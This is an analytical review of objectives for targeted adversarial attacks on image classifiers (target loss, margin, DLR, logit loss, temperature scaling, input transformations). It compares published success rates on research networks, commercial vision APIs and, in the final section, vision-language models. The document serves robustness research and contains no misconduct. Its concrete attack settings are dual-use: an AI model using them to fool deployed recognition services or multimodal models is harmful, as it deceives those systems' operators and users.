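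This is weaker evidence against the target loss than it looks, because two of the printed formulas can't be right. The formula for the target loss has its sign reversed, and the "logarithm" objective takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. If the intended formula was −log(2p_t), it equals the target loss minus log 2 and so has the same gradient, yet the "logarithm" objective did almost as well as the logit gap.

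Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the difficulty of choosing c, the weight on the objective relative to distance. The target's probability barely responds to small changes near the original image, so c has to be enormous for the attack to move at all. Once the probability starts to respond, the same c outweighs the distance term. For the objective "0.5 minus target probability", the average c was a million. They apply this explanation to the target loss too, but the slope of that loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 at the start, not close to zero. The difficulty doesn't affect a sign attack with a fixed budget, which has no c.

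### How the margin handles a third class

The chosen objective is

f(x') = max(0, highest rival logit − z_t)

The objective f reaches zero only when no other class has a higher logit than the target. In the earlier example where a third class took over, the final logits were 0 for the target, −2.0 for the true class and 4.2 for the rival r. The loss difference was +2, which looks like success, but f was 4.2. An attack that recomputes f at every step would have started lowering r's logit as soon as it exceeded the true class's.

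The margin is closely related to the target loss. Since f equals the highest of all the logits minus z_t, the two formulas differ in one term:

- margin: maxⱼ zⱼ − z_t
- target loss: log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_t

The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum. It exceeds the true maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, and by much less when one class scores far above the rest. For the dog photograph with "aeroplane" as the target, the margin is 5 and the target loss is 5.13. The target loss spreads its weight across all the non-target classes in proportion to their probabilities, whereas the margin puts it all on the highest-scoring one.

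On a correctly classified image, the target class's leading rival is the true class, so the margin and the loss difference have the same gradient. A one-step attack therefore produces the same perturbation with either objective. The gradients differ only after another class replaces the true class as the leading rival.

Even then, a margin doesn't guarantee success under sign steps. The same linear classifier, in which the target's logit is always 0, shows why. With ε = 0.8 and steps of 0.1, an attack on the margin goes as follows:

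| Step | Change to the inputs | z_y | z_r | Leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | y |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | y |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | r |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | y |
| 8 | 0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | r |
| 9 | 0.1, 0.8, −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | y |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | r |

From step 2 onwards, the attack alternates between the two rivals. Each step undoes the previous step's changes to the first and third inputs, so only the change to the second input accumulates. Once that input reaches its limit, the attack alternates forever between the same two positions, and in both a rival scores higher than the target. The attack stalls in the same way with smaller steps.

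The sign function causes this result. The gradient against y is (3, 1, −1) and the gradient against r is (−1, 1, 4). Their sum is (2, 2, 3), so combining them before taking the sign raises all three inputs and reaches the target. The target loss combines them this way, which is why it succeeded on this classifier.

### Comparisons that also change the optimiser

Carlini and Wagner also compared their margin attack with the iterative targeted sign attack under a limit on the largest change to any pixel value. The table repeats the sign attack's average limits beside the margin attack's, in levels out of 255.

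| Images | Target | Margin, with Adam | Target loss, with sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | random | 41 | 48 |
| Handwritten digits | hardest | 59 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet | random | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet | hardest | 2.6 | 7.7 |

The margin attack needed less change in every row but one, and always reached its target. But the attacks differ in much more than their objectives. The margin attack used Adam with raw gradients and penalised only changes above a threshold, which it lowered by 10% after each successful round. It was also about ten times slower. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so the table doesn't show how a margin would perform in a sign attack.

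To isolate the effect of the true-class term, an experimenter would run sign attacks on β J(x', y) − J(x', t) with β = 0 and β = 1 and report the target success rate for each. The network, images, targets, budget, step size and number of steps would stay the same.

### Defensive distillation and the vanishing true-class gradient

Defensive distillation makes a network extremely confident. The defender trains a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The defender sets T back to 1 when deploying the second network.

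Training divides the logits by T, so the second network learns to produce logits roughly T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Suppose distillation multiplies the dog photograph's logits by 100, giving 400 for "dog", 200 for "wolf" and −100 for "aeroplane". In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities round to exactly 1, 0 and 0. The directions in which each objective pushes the logits become:

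| Objective | dog | wolf | aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the true-class loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the target loss | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Raise the loss difference | −1 | 0 | +1 |

On a distilled model, untargeted FGSM has no gradient to follow, while a targeted step has a strong one. The target loss and the loss difference give identical steps because the true-class term contributes nothing. Distillation is therefore a reason to avoid using the true-class loss alone, but not a reason to add it to the target loss.

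Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, derived the same limits and tested them on a network trained to distinguish two handwritten digits, distilled at T = 30. Most images kept their correct label under FGSM, but the one-step targeted sign attack, its iterative version and Carlini and Wagner's attack all succeeded. With two classes, FGSM and the one-step targeted attack are identical in exact arithmetic, so rounding must have caused the difference. Katzir and Elovici plot the logits but give no success rates.

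The paper also argues that nobody can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because both training and targeted attacks need a large gradient when the loss is large. This goes too far, because a slope of −1 with respect to the target's logit does not determine how much a small change to the image can move that logit. A defender could make the logits less sensitive to the image while leaving the loss function trainable.

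Their experiment also conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's report that all earlier attacks, including targeted ones, failed on distilled networks. The settings differed, since Carlini and Wagner used ten classes and T = 100. The software might also matter, because a program that rounds the target's probability to 0 before taking its logarithm can lose the gradient, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits keeps it. This may not fully explain the conflict, because distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign attack after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

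The margin attack in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" avoids the softmax and reached the target class on every image tested against distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 change the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

### Dividing by the spread of the logits

A defender can multiply all the logits by 100 without changing any of the classifier's answers. This also multiplies the margin by 100, although the attack is no closer to success or further from it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed an objective that such scaling doesn't affect, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The untargeted version, which the attacker maximises,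 is

DLR = (highest wrong-class logit − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

and the targeted version is

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The numerator of the targeted version is the loss difference. The denominator is the highest logit minus the average of the third and fourth highest. If a fourth class, "cat", has a logit of 1 in the dog example, the sorted logits are 4, 2, 1 and −1. With "aeroplane" as the target, the targeted DLR is −5/4, or −1.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −500/400, which is still −1.25. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the value either.

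The targeted denominator uses two lower classes to avoid a zero gradient when the true class ranks first and the target third. In that case, the numerator and the untargeted denominator would be the same gap with opposite signs, so the ratio would always be −1.

Multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change the step a sign attack takes, unless rounding interferes. An attacker who treats the denominator as a fixed number therefore gets exactly the loss-difference step. But the denominator depends on the image, and if the attacker differentiates it too, the dog example gives these weights on the logits: +0.06 for "dog", 0 for "wolf", −0.16 for "cat" and +0.09 for "aeroplane". The attack then slightly favours raising the true class, because this widens the spread and brings the ratio closer to −1. This happens whenever the true class ranks first and the target lies below the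 average of the third and fourth logits, so it affects most low-ranked targets.

Like the loss difference, the targeted DLR also fails to show whether a third class has a higher logit than the target. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that its value cannot show which class the classifier outputs. They replace z_y in the numerator with the highest logit among the non-target classes, so that the sign of the ratio shows whether the classifier outputs the target.

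Croce and Hein compared the true-class loss, the margin and the DLR in untargeted attacks on 43 networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They optimised all three with Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls.

| Untargeted objective | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|
| True-class loss | 54.00% |
| Margin | 49.46% |
| DLR | 48.53% |

On individual networks, attacks using the margin left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the DLR, and at most 5 points lower. The DLR's division therefore helped mainly by avoiding occasional bad failures. These results favour both logit-based objectives over the true-class loss, but they don't cover the target loss, which keeps a large gradient on confident networks.

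### Objectives for attacks that query the model

A query-based attack can use any of these objectives if the model returns its scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs no gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model and keeps the change only if the objective improves. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds.

For untargeted attacks, they used a margin. They tried the corresponding margin for targeted attacks but found it needed too many queries, especially on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suggest that the leading rival keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel out. The two-rival example above stalls for the same reason, even though it uses gradients. They switched to the target loss because it depends on the scores of all the classes.

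The margin also depends only on the scores of the target and its highest-ranked rival. Suppose a new square lowers the scores of the second- and third-ranked rivals relative to the target but leaves the gap between the target and the top rival unchanged. The margin stays the same, so an attack that uses it discards the square. An attack that uses the target loss keeps the square because that loss falls.

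With the target loss and a budget of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 13 levels out of 255), Square Attack reached a random target on all 1,000 images tested against Inception v3. It needed 4,584 queries on average, compared with 6,662 for the best competing method. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried both objectives in the same attack, so their choice of the target loss is evidence in its favor. However, they give no figures for the margin version, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

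Willmott and colleagues chose the loss difference for the harder task of finding a single perturbation for many images with one or two queries per image. In the two-query version, the attacker adds a small pattern to an image in one query and subtracts it in the other. The difference between the two scores gives a rough estimate of the slope, and the attacker averages these estimates over many images before taking a sign step.

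| Classifier | Budget (0–255 scale) | Target | Queries per image | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.5 | each class in turn | 2 | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | each class in turn | 1 | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | each class in turn | 2 | 51.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.75 | ocarina | 1 | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.75 | ocarina | 2 | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.75 | panpipe | 2 | 51.3% |
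| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.75 | terrapin | 2 | 51.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 66% for ImageNet with two queries, but its detailed results show 44% to 52%. The 66.8% result is for handwritten digits. Each two-query ImageNet attack took 4 million queries in total, and the one-query attack took 40 million.

These results show that the objective can work, but Willmott and colleagues don't compare it with the target loss. The objective may not have been a plain loss difference in practice, because the attack can use unlabelled images. For those images, it needs the paper's substitute for the true label, which makes the objective a margin.

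The success of a margin here doesn't necessarily contradict Square Attack's results. Willmott and colleagues average their objective over many images, which will often have different leading rivals, so the average reflects many rivals even though each image contributes only one. Square Attack works on a single image, without this averaging.

### Rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient

Another way to protect an attack from extreme logits is to keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits first. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network whose defence produced very large logits. An untargeted PGD attack on the true-class loss was ineffective because almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective.

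Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, work out how to choose that constant. If the attacker multiplies all the logits by c, the main part of the true-class gradient is proportional to

c(1 − p₍₁₎)

where p₍₁₎ is the leading class's probability after rescaling. Rounding does the most damage when this factor is small. A large c makes p₍₁₎ round to 1, while a very small c shrinks the factor directly, so the best value lies in between.

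For two classes, the factor is largest when rescaling reduces the gap between the logits to about 1.28. An earlier method, MIFPE, always rescales the gap between the two highest logits to 1, which already gives 97% of the maximum in the two-class case. Yu and colleagues' method, T-MIFPE, instead recomputes the best scale at every step.

Their analysis also covers targeted attacks. Before the attack succeeds, the corresponding factor is c(p₍₁₎ − p_t), which stays large when the model is confident in another class. After the attack succeeds, the factor becomes c(1 − p₍₁₎), the same as for an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded. As in the earlier two-class example, rounding is a problem for the target loss mainly after the model already predicts the target class.

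The experiments report the accuracy left after the attack and not the target success rate. Each attack ran for 100 steps with momentum and the same schedule of step sizes. These are four of the networks:

| Network | Budget (0–255 scale) | True-class loss | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 8 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% |
| CIFAR-10, "neural level sets" defence | 8 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% |
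| CIFAR-10, "YOPO" defence | 8 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% |

The second network is the one Croce and Hein used to demonstrate rescaling. Attacks using the ordinary true-class loss barely lowered its accuracy from the clean 81.30%, which made it look almost fully robust. The differences are much smaller on the other networks. The margin did more damage than the true-class loss on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested at this budget, but slightly less on all five handwritten-digit networks. T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 percentage points and was marginally worse on ImageNet.

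Yu and colleagues attribute the gains over ordinary cross-entropy to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the network with very large logits, but rescaling also changes how much weight each class receives. Halving the logits of the original three-class dog photograph raises the probability of "wolf" from 12% to 25%, so the target loss would put about twice as much weight on lowering the "wolf" logit. Some of the two-point gains on other networks may come from the resulting change in the gradient's direction. Running the unscaled loss in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, because it reduces rounding errors without changing the weights.

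## Choosing the objective when the model is hidden

When the attacker knows the model, the objective's behavior hardly matters once the classifier outputs the target class. An attacker who can neither compute gradients on the model nor query it has to make the image on a substitute model. The target's lead over the other classes on the substitute then has to be large enough that the hidden model, which papers on transfer call the victim, also outputs the target. Much of the work on objectives for this setting therefore concerns the steps an attack takes after the substitute outputs the target.

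### From the substitute to the victim

The attacker runs an iterative sign attack on the substitute model and submits only the final image to the hidden model. To succeed, the image must make the hidden model score the target class above all others, even though that model has learned different features from the substitute. This is harder than causing just any error.

In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured both outcomes on the same images. They made 1,000 targeted images on ResNet-50, using momentum and smoothed gradients, and tested them on ten networks trained in various ways to be robust. On average, these networks assigned the target label to 3.8% of the images, but misclassified 35.3% of those they had classified correctly before the attack.

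They also compared the features that the networks computed. For each image, they listed the 100 images with the most similar features, then measured how much two lists overlapped. On clean images, the overlap between ResNet-50, the substitute, and a set of ordinary victims averaged 0.42. The attack disrupted the substitute's features much more than the victims'. The overlap between a network's lists before and after the attack was 0.32 for the victims but only 0.10 for ResNet-50.

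*Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, includes an example of a targeted attack that fails to transfer to another model. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, a probability of 0.96 of being a bulbul. An attack with the target "church" reduced that probability to 0.0, but Inception v3 still gave "bulbul" a probability of 0.87 for the altered image.

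A large lead on the substitute can make up for a weaker effect on the victim. Suppose "aeroplane" starts 5 logits behind "dog" on both networks, and the victim's gap moves only a third as far as the substitute's. Moving "aeroplane" from 5 behind to 10 ahead on the substitute changes that gap by 15, so the victim's gap changes by 5 and the two classes tie. The attacker therefore needs a lead of more than 10 on the substitute, where the target's probability is already about 99.99%.

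### A Poincaré distance and a triplet term

*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) attributes poor transfer to two defects of the target loss. Its gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1, so older gradients dominate the momentum total and successive steps become too similar. The loss also doesn't require the image to move far from the true class.

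For the first defect, they replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which comes from hyperbolic geometry. Let u be the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and let v be a list with 0.9999 for the target and 0 for every other class. The attacker minimises

d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers. Distances grow rapidly as a point approaches length 1, and v is almost there, so the gradient is supposed to grow as u approaches v. With 1,000 classes, however, u comes close to length 1 only if one logit far outweighs all the others put together. That may be why the gradient grew only mildly when Li and colleagues measured it over 20 steps, although the cross-entropy gradient shrank over the same steps.

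For the second defect, they added a triplet term, which compares the image's distance from the target class with its distance from the true class. With their definition of distance, it simplifies to

[(|z_y| − |z_t|) / ‖z‖ + 0.007]₊

where the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into 0. If both logits are positive, minimising this term raises the loss difference, z_t − z_y, relative to the overall size of the logits. The term becomes 0 once the target's lead exceeds 0.7% of ‖z‖, so it stops acting soon after the target overtakes the true class on the substitute. The absolute values cause another problem. Taken literally, the formula pushes a negative target logit, such as the −1 for "aeroplane" in the dog photograph, further down. The term has a weight of only 0.01, so the Poincaré distance can outweigh this push.

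Their main experiment used six ImageNet networks, with five as a combined substitute and the sixth as the victim, each in turn. The budget was ε = 16 and the attack took 20 steps. These are the average target success rates on the victim:

| Objective | With random resizing | With smoothed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| Poincaré distance | 35.9% | 38.3% |
| Poincaré distance and triplet term | 38.0% | 39.4% |

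The triplet term added 2.1 and 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 and 7.7 for the Poincaré distance. The triplet term helped on every victim in both settings, by 0.2 to 4.0 points. As intended, the victim classified fewer images correctly when the triplet term was added than with the Poincaré distance alone.

### The target logit alone, and more steps

Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler objective, the logit loss:

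L = −z_t

Minimising this loss raises the target's logit and puts no direct pressure on any other class. The attack also ran for 300 steps, whereas earlier work on targeted transfer typically stopped at 20 or fewer. A hundred steps took about one second per image, so computing power wouldn't realistically limit an attacker to 20.

The experiments tested each objective at each number of steps, so the effects of the two can be separated. All these attacks used ε = 16, a step size of 2, momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing.

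| Substitute → victim | Target loss, 20 steps | Target loss, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
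| Inception v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, changing only the objective adds 2.4 points, changing only the number of steps adds 15.7, and changing both adds 45.6. More than half of the gain from changing both therefore comes from their combination. Attacks using the target loss improve little in the later steps, while those using the logit loss keep improving. With VGG-16 as the substitute, extra steps don't help the target loss at all.

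The choice of networks matters at least as much as the objective. Even with the logit loss and 300 steps, Inception v3 assigned the target class to fewer than 10% of the images, and none of the objectives worked well with Inception v3 as the substitute.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the Poincaré experiment with five similar substitutes and one victim. At 20 steps, the Poincaré-triplet loss beat the target loss by 56.8% to 51.6%, but at 100 steps it lost by 84.4% to 87.7%. The logit loss reached 88.1%. The advantage that Li and colleagues found for the Poincaré-triplet loss seems to depend on stopping early. With enough steps and similar substitutes, the choice among these objectives makes little difference.

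The choice of objective matters more for difficult targets. The logit loss did about six points worse than the target loss on second-ranked targets, but on least-likely targets it succeeded 52.8% of the time, about twice the target loss's rate.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Carlini and Wagner's margin, which did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the substitute. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits, as the margin does, limits how far the target's logit can rise. Another possible reason is that, unless the attacker sets a minimum lead, the standard margin becomes 0 as soon as the target has the highest logit. The attack would then stop, although a transfer attack needs to continue past that point.

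### Rescaling the logits

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 attacked images on ResNet-50. Under the target loss, the target logit's lead over the logits of competing classes grew quickly and levelled off at around 10. Further steps lowered the target and competing logits together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing, but the competing logits also rose considerably.

They proposed keeping cross-entropy but dividing every logit by a constant T:

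J_T(x, t) = log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)) − z_t/T

With T = 5, a lead of 10 counts as a lead of 2, so the loss still drives the attack to increase it. T also determines how the objective divides its downward push among the rivals. The first two columns after T show this division for the clean dog photograph with "aeroplane" as the target. The remaining columns show target success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps with ε = 16.

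| T | Push on "dog" | Push on "wolf" | Substitute ResNet-50 | Substitute VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 (ordinary target loss) | 88% | 12% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| 50 | 51% | 49% | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| Logit loss | none | none | 71.8% | 13.9% |

A very small T puts almost all the push on the leading rival class, as a margin loss does. A very large T spreads the push so thinly over ImageNet's 999 rival classes that the objective is practically the same as the logit loss, and the success rates converge. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the attack works best at a T in between, which puts some push on many rivals. VGG-16 needs a larger T, so an attacker has to tune T for each substitute.

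To avoid the tuning, Weng and colleagues also tried rescaling the gap between the two highest logits to 1 at every step, as MIFPE does. The attack then succeeded 76.5% of the time when transferred from ResNet-50 and 14.5% when transferred from VGG-16. On least-likely targets, however, its success rate was only 23.0%, compared with 62.5% for T = 10.

Their third objective uses the angle between the image's features in the network's last layer, φ, and the weights that this layer assigns to the target, W_t:

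L = −(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ‖)

This worked best on least-likely targets, at 66.3%, but almost never transferred from VGG-16. Combining it with T = 5 gave the highest rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 82.4%. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) extends this approach by also accounting for the standard deviation of the logits.

The size of the improvement over the plain target loss is less certain for least-likely targets. Weng and colleagues report a 7.0% success rate for the plain loss, but Zhao and colleagues report 25.1% in what should be the same test. Their figures for the logit loss agree to within half a percentage point.

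### Does the gradient vanish?

Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, yet all three of these groups attribute the weakness of the target loss to its vanishing gradient. In the experiments with T, the gradient at T = 100 is roughly a hundredth the size of the logit loss's gradient, but the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is 72.3%, compared with 71.8% for the logit loss. Liu, Peng and colleagues also found that the average gradient size was only weakly related to transfer when they compared methods of transforming the input.

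A gradient that shrinks during the attack can still matter if the attack uses momentum. The algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper adds each raw gradient to a running total. If an early gradient entry is 1 and later ones are −0.01, the total stays positive for another 99 steps, even though every new entry is negative. Dong and colleagues' original momentum attack prevents this by normalising the gradients. Zhao and colleagues' paper gives the normalised version, and Zeng and colleagues' paper gives the unnormalised one. The vanishing-gradient explanation may therefore be right for only some implementations.

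Rounding is an unlikely cause in 32-bit arithmetic, because the lead stopped growing at around 10, and the target's probability doesn't round to 1 until the lead reaches about 17. In 16-bit arithmetic, which Yu and colleagues also analyze, the probability would round to 1 at a lead of about 8.

Another possible explanation is the gradient's direction rather than its size. Once the substitute predicts the target class, the plain target loss pushes mainly against the few rival classes that score highest there, which may not be the highest on the victim. A larger T spreads the push over more rivals. The existing experiments don't separate this effect from that of momentum, because changing T alters both the direction of each gradient and how quickly the gradients shrink. Comparing T = 1 with T = 5 in an attack that normalises every gradient before adding it to the momentum total could separate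 them.

Gradient size is more likely to matter when no sign function is involved. A generator, a network that outputs perturbations for any image, learns from gradients averaged over many images, so images with tiny gradients contribute little. When Weng and colleagues trained a generator with T = 5 instead of the plain target loss, the average target success rate across five networks, including the substitute, rose from 80.2% to 92.0%.

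### Lowering the true class as well

The logit loss has no term for the true class, and *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) points out that the true class's logit may therefore rise along with the target's. Suppose the attack on the dog photograph raises the "aeroplane" logit by 12 and the "dog" logit by 4 on the substitute, which then predicts "aeroplane" by 11 to 8. If "aeroplane" rises by only 6 on the victim while "dog" still rises by 4, the victim predicts "dog" by 8 to 5. Had the attack kept "dog" at its original 4, both networks would have predicted "aeroplane".

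The paper's balanced logit loss addresses this by including both logits in the objective. Zeng and colleagues do the same with an explicit weight, minimising

L = −(z_t − 0.2 z_y)

This resembles the loss difference, but the true class has only a fifth of the target's weight.

After 150 of the 200 steps, the attack also starts to lower the scores of the ten other classes with the highest confidence on the substitute. Some of these may resemble the target. If the target is a bird, for example, lowering the scores of other birds could lower the target's score too. The attack therefore uses only the part of the gradient from these ten classes that is perpendicular to the main gradient.

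With ε = 16, the complete method achieved an average target success rate of 23.3% over twelve pairs of substitutes and victims, compared with 21.8% for the logit loss. The largest gain, from 42.6% to 48.1%, was with DenseNet-121 as the substitute and ResNet-50 as the victim. Three pairs showed no change, and one fell by 0.1 points. With three dissimilar substitutes combined, the average rose from 65.0% to 67.9%. The complete method also suppresses other classes, so the contribution of the true-class term is unknown.

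The triplet experiment is a cleaner test because it adds only one term, and the gain was one or two points. An explicit true-class term therefore seems to help transfer slightly, but much less than rescaling the logits does. None of these experiments tested the full loss difference. The poor results at T = 0.5 may not count against it. Both objectives concentrate on a single rival, but at T = 0.5 that rival is whichever class currently ranks highest on the substitute, while the loss difference always lowers the true class, which is the one that returned in the bulbul example.

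*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses untargeted gradients in another way. The method generates an untargeted and a targeted image together and makes their gradients compete during the attack. It is unclear whether this competition works for the same reason as a true-class term.

### How much comes from transforming the input

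Nearly all the success rates above come from attacks that also resized the image at random. Zhao and colleagues tested the standard additions to the target loss separately. Random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference.

Liu, Peng and colleagues developed random resizing into a stronger transformation called S4ST. In most steps, it either shrinks the image and fills the border with zeros, or enlarges a random crop, by a factor of up to 1.7. It does this separately to six blocks of the image and adds a random flip or a change in colour, brightness or contrast. They chose the settings by checking whether the substitute still classified attacked images as the target class after other transformations, and did not use any victim model.

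They kept the objective fixed, using a margin-based version of cross-entropy like the one from Weng and colleagues. They used ResNet-50 as the substitute, with ε = 16 and 900 steps, and attacked fourteen ordinary ImageNet networks.

| Transformation | Average target success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (DI) | 22.4% |
| Placing the image on 3D objects (ODI) | 58.1% |
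| Best earlier combination (H-Aug) | 68.8% |
| S4ST, scaling only | 58.2% |
| S4ST, complete | 83.0% |

Only the transformation differs between these rows, so it accounts for the whole range from 0.8% to 83.0%. Combining these results with those of Weng and colleagues gives a rough comparison between objectives and transformations for a single difficult pair, ResNet-50 to Inception v3:

| Objective | Transformation | Steps | Target success rate |
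|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss | Random resizing | 20 | 2.3% |
| Target loss | Random resizing | 300 | 4.6% |
| Margin-based cross-entropy | Random resizing | 300 | 12.2% |
| Margin-based cross-entropy | None | 900 | 0.6% |
| Margin-based cross-entropy | Random resizing | 900 | 15.4% |
| Margin-based cross-entropy | S4ST | 900 | 85.9% |

The better objective nearly triples the success rate when the transformation stays the same. Tripling the number of steps adds only about three points, while replacing random resizing with S4ST adds 70. The first three rows come from different code and possibly different copies of the networks, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

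Liu, Peng and colleagues report that specialised objectives fail without transformations. Testing plain cross-entropy with S4ST would show whether the objective still matters once the transformation is strong. An experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that it matters less. They added the 3D-object transformation and replaced the logit loss with cross-entropy at T = 5. The average success rate over nine victims rose from 53.4% to 55.5% with ResNet-50 as the substitute, and from 37.7% to 41.9% with VGG-16. But they didn't include the plain target loss in that comparison.

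Other recent methods also keep the objective largely unchanged. *Everywhere Attack* attacks the whole image and its separate regions at the same time, which raised the logit attack's success rate by 28.8% to 300% in relative terms. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes an attacked image and averages the versions produced along the way, instead of keeping only the last.

Longer attacks have become standard. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and set up a common benchmark that runs targeted attacks for 300 steps and untargeted ones for 10. Plain cross-entropy also remains in use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a targeted transfer attack that minimises the target loss with no true-class term. If the substitute is randomised, the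 attack averages the loss over several runs.

An attacker with a large set of photographs can also train a generator for each target or retrain the substitute. In a test with ten targets, the best of these methods used 1.2 million images and had an average success rate of 71.6%, while S4ST reached 77.7% without extra images. Victim models trained on adversarial examples are still much harder to attack. With one substitute, S4ST reached the target on 89.2% of images when the victim had only very light adversarial training, but on 2.2% for the most resistant victim.

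### Commercial services and vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues made 100 targeted images on four combined networks and submitted them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared among the top ten results for 7% of the images made with the target loss and 18% of those made with the logit loss. The correct label disappeared from the results for 51% of the images with either loss. The logit loss therefore made the chosen label appear more often without causing more errors.

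Liu, Peng and colleagues later got much higher rates from the same service and two others, using 100 images and five targets.

| Service | S4ST, one substitute | S4ST, several substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Azure | 66.8% | 93.0% |
| Baidu | 87.0% | 96.0% |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the targets differed and Google may have changed its model in between. The five targets, which included "street sign" and "goose", may also be easier than randomly chosen ones.

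The same images also worked on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Liu, Peng and colleagues asked four of these models to describe each image and then choose the best match from six labels: the true one, the target and four random ones. On average, the models chose the target 58.2% of the time with one substitute and 83.8% with several. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it least often, at 37.8% and 69.8%. As a check, they gave Qwen3-VL 8B the clean images, and it chose the true label 99% of the time and never chose the target.

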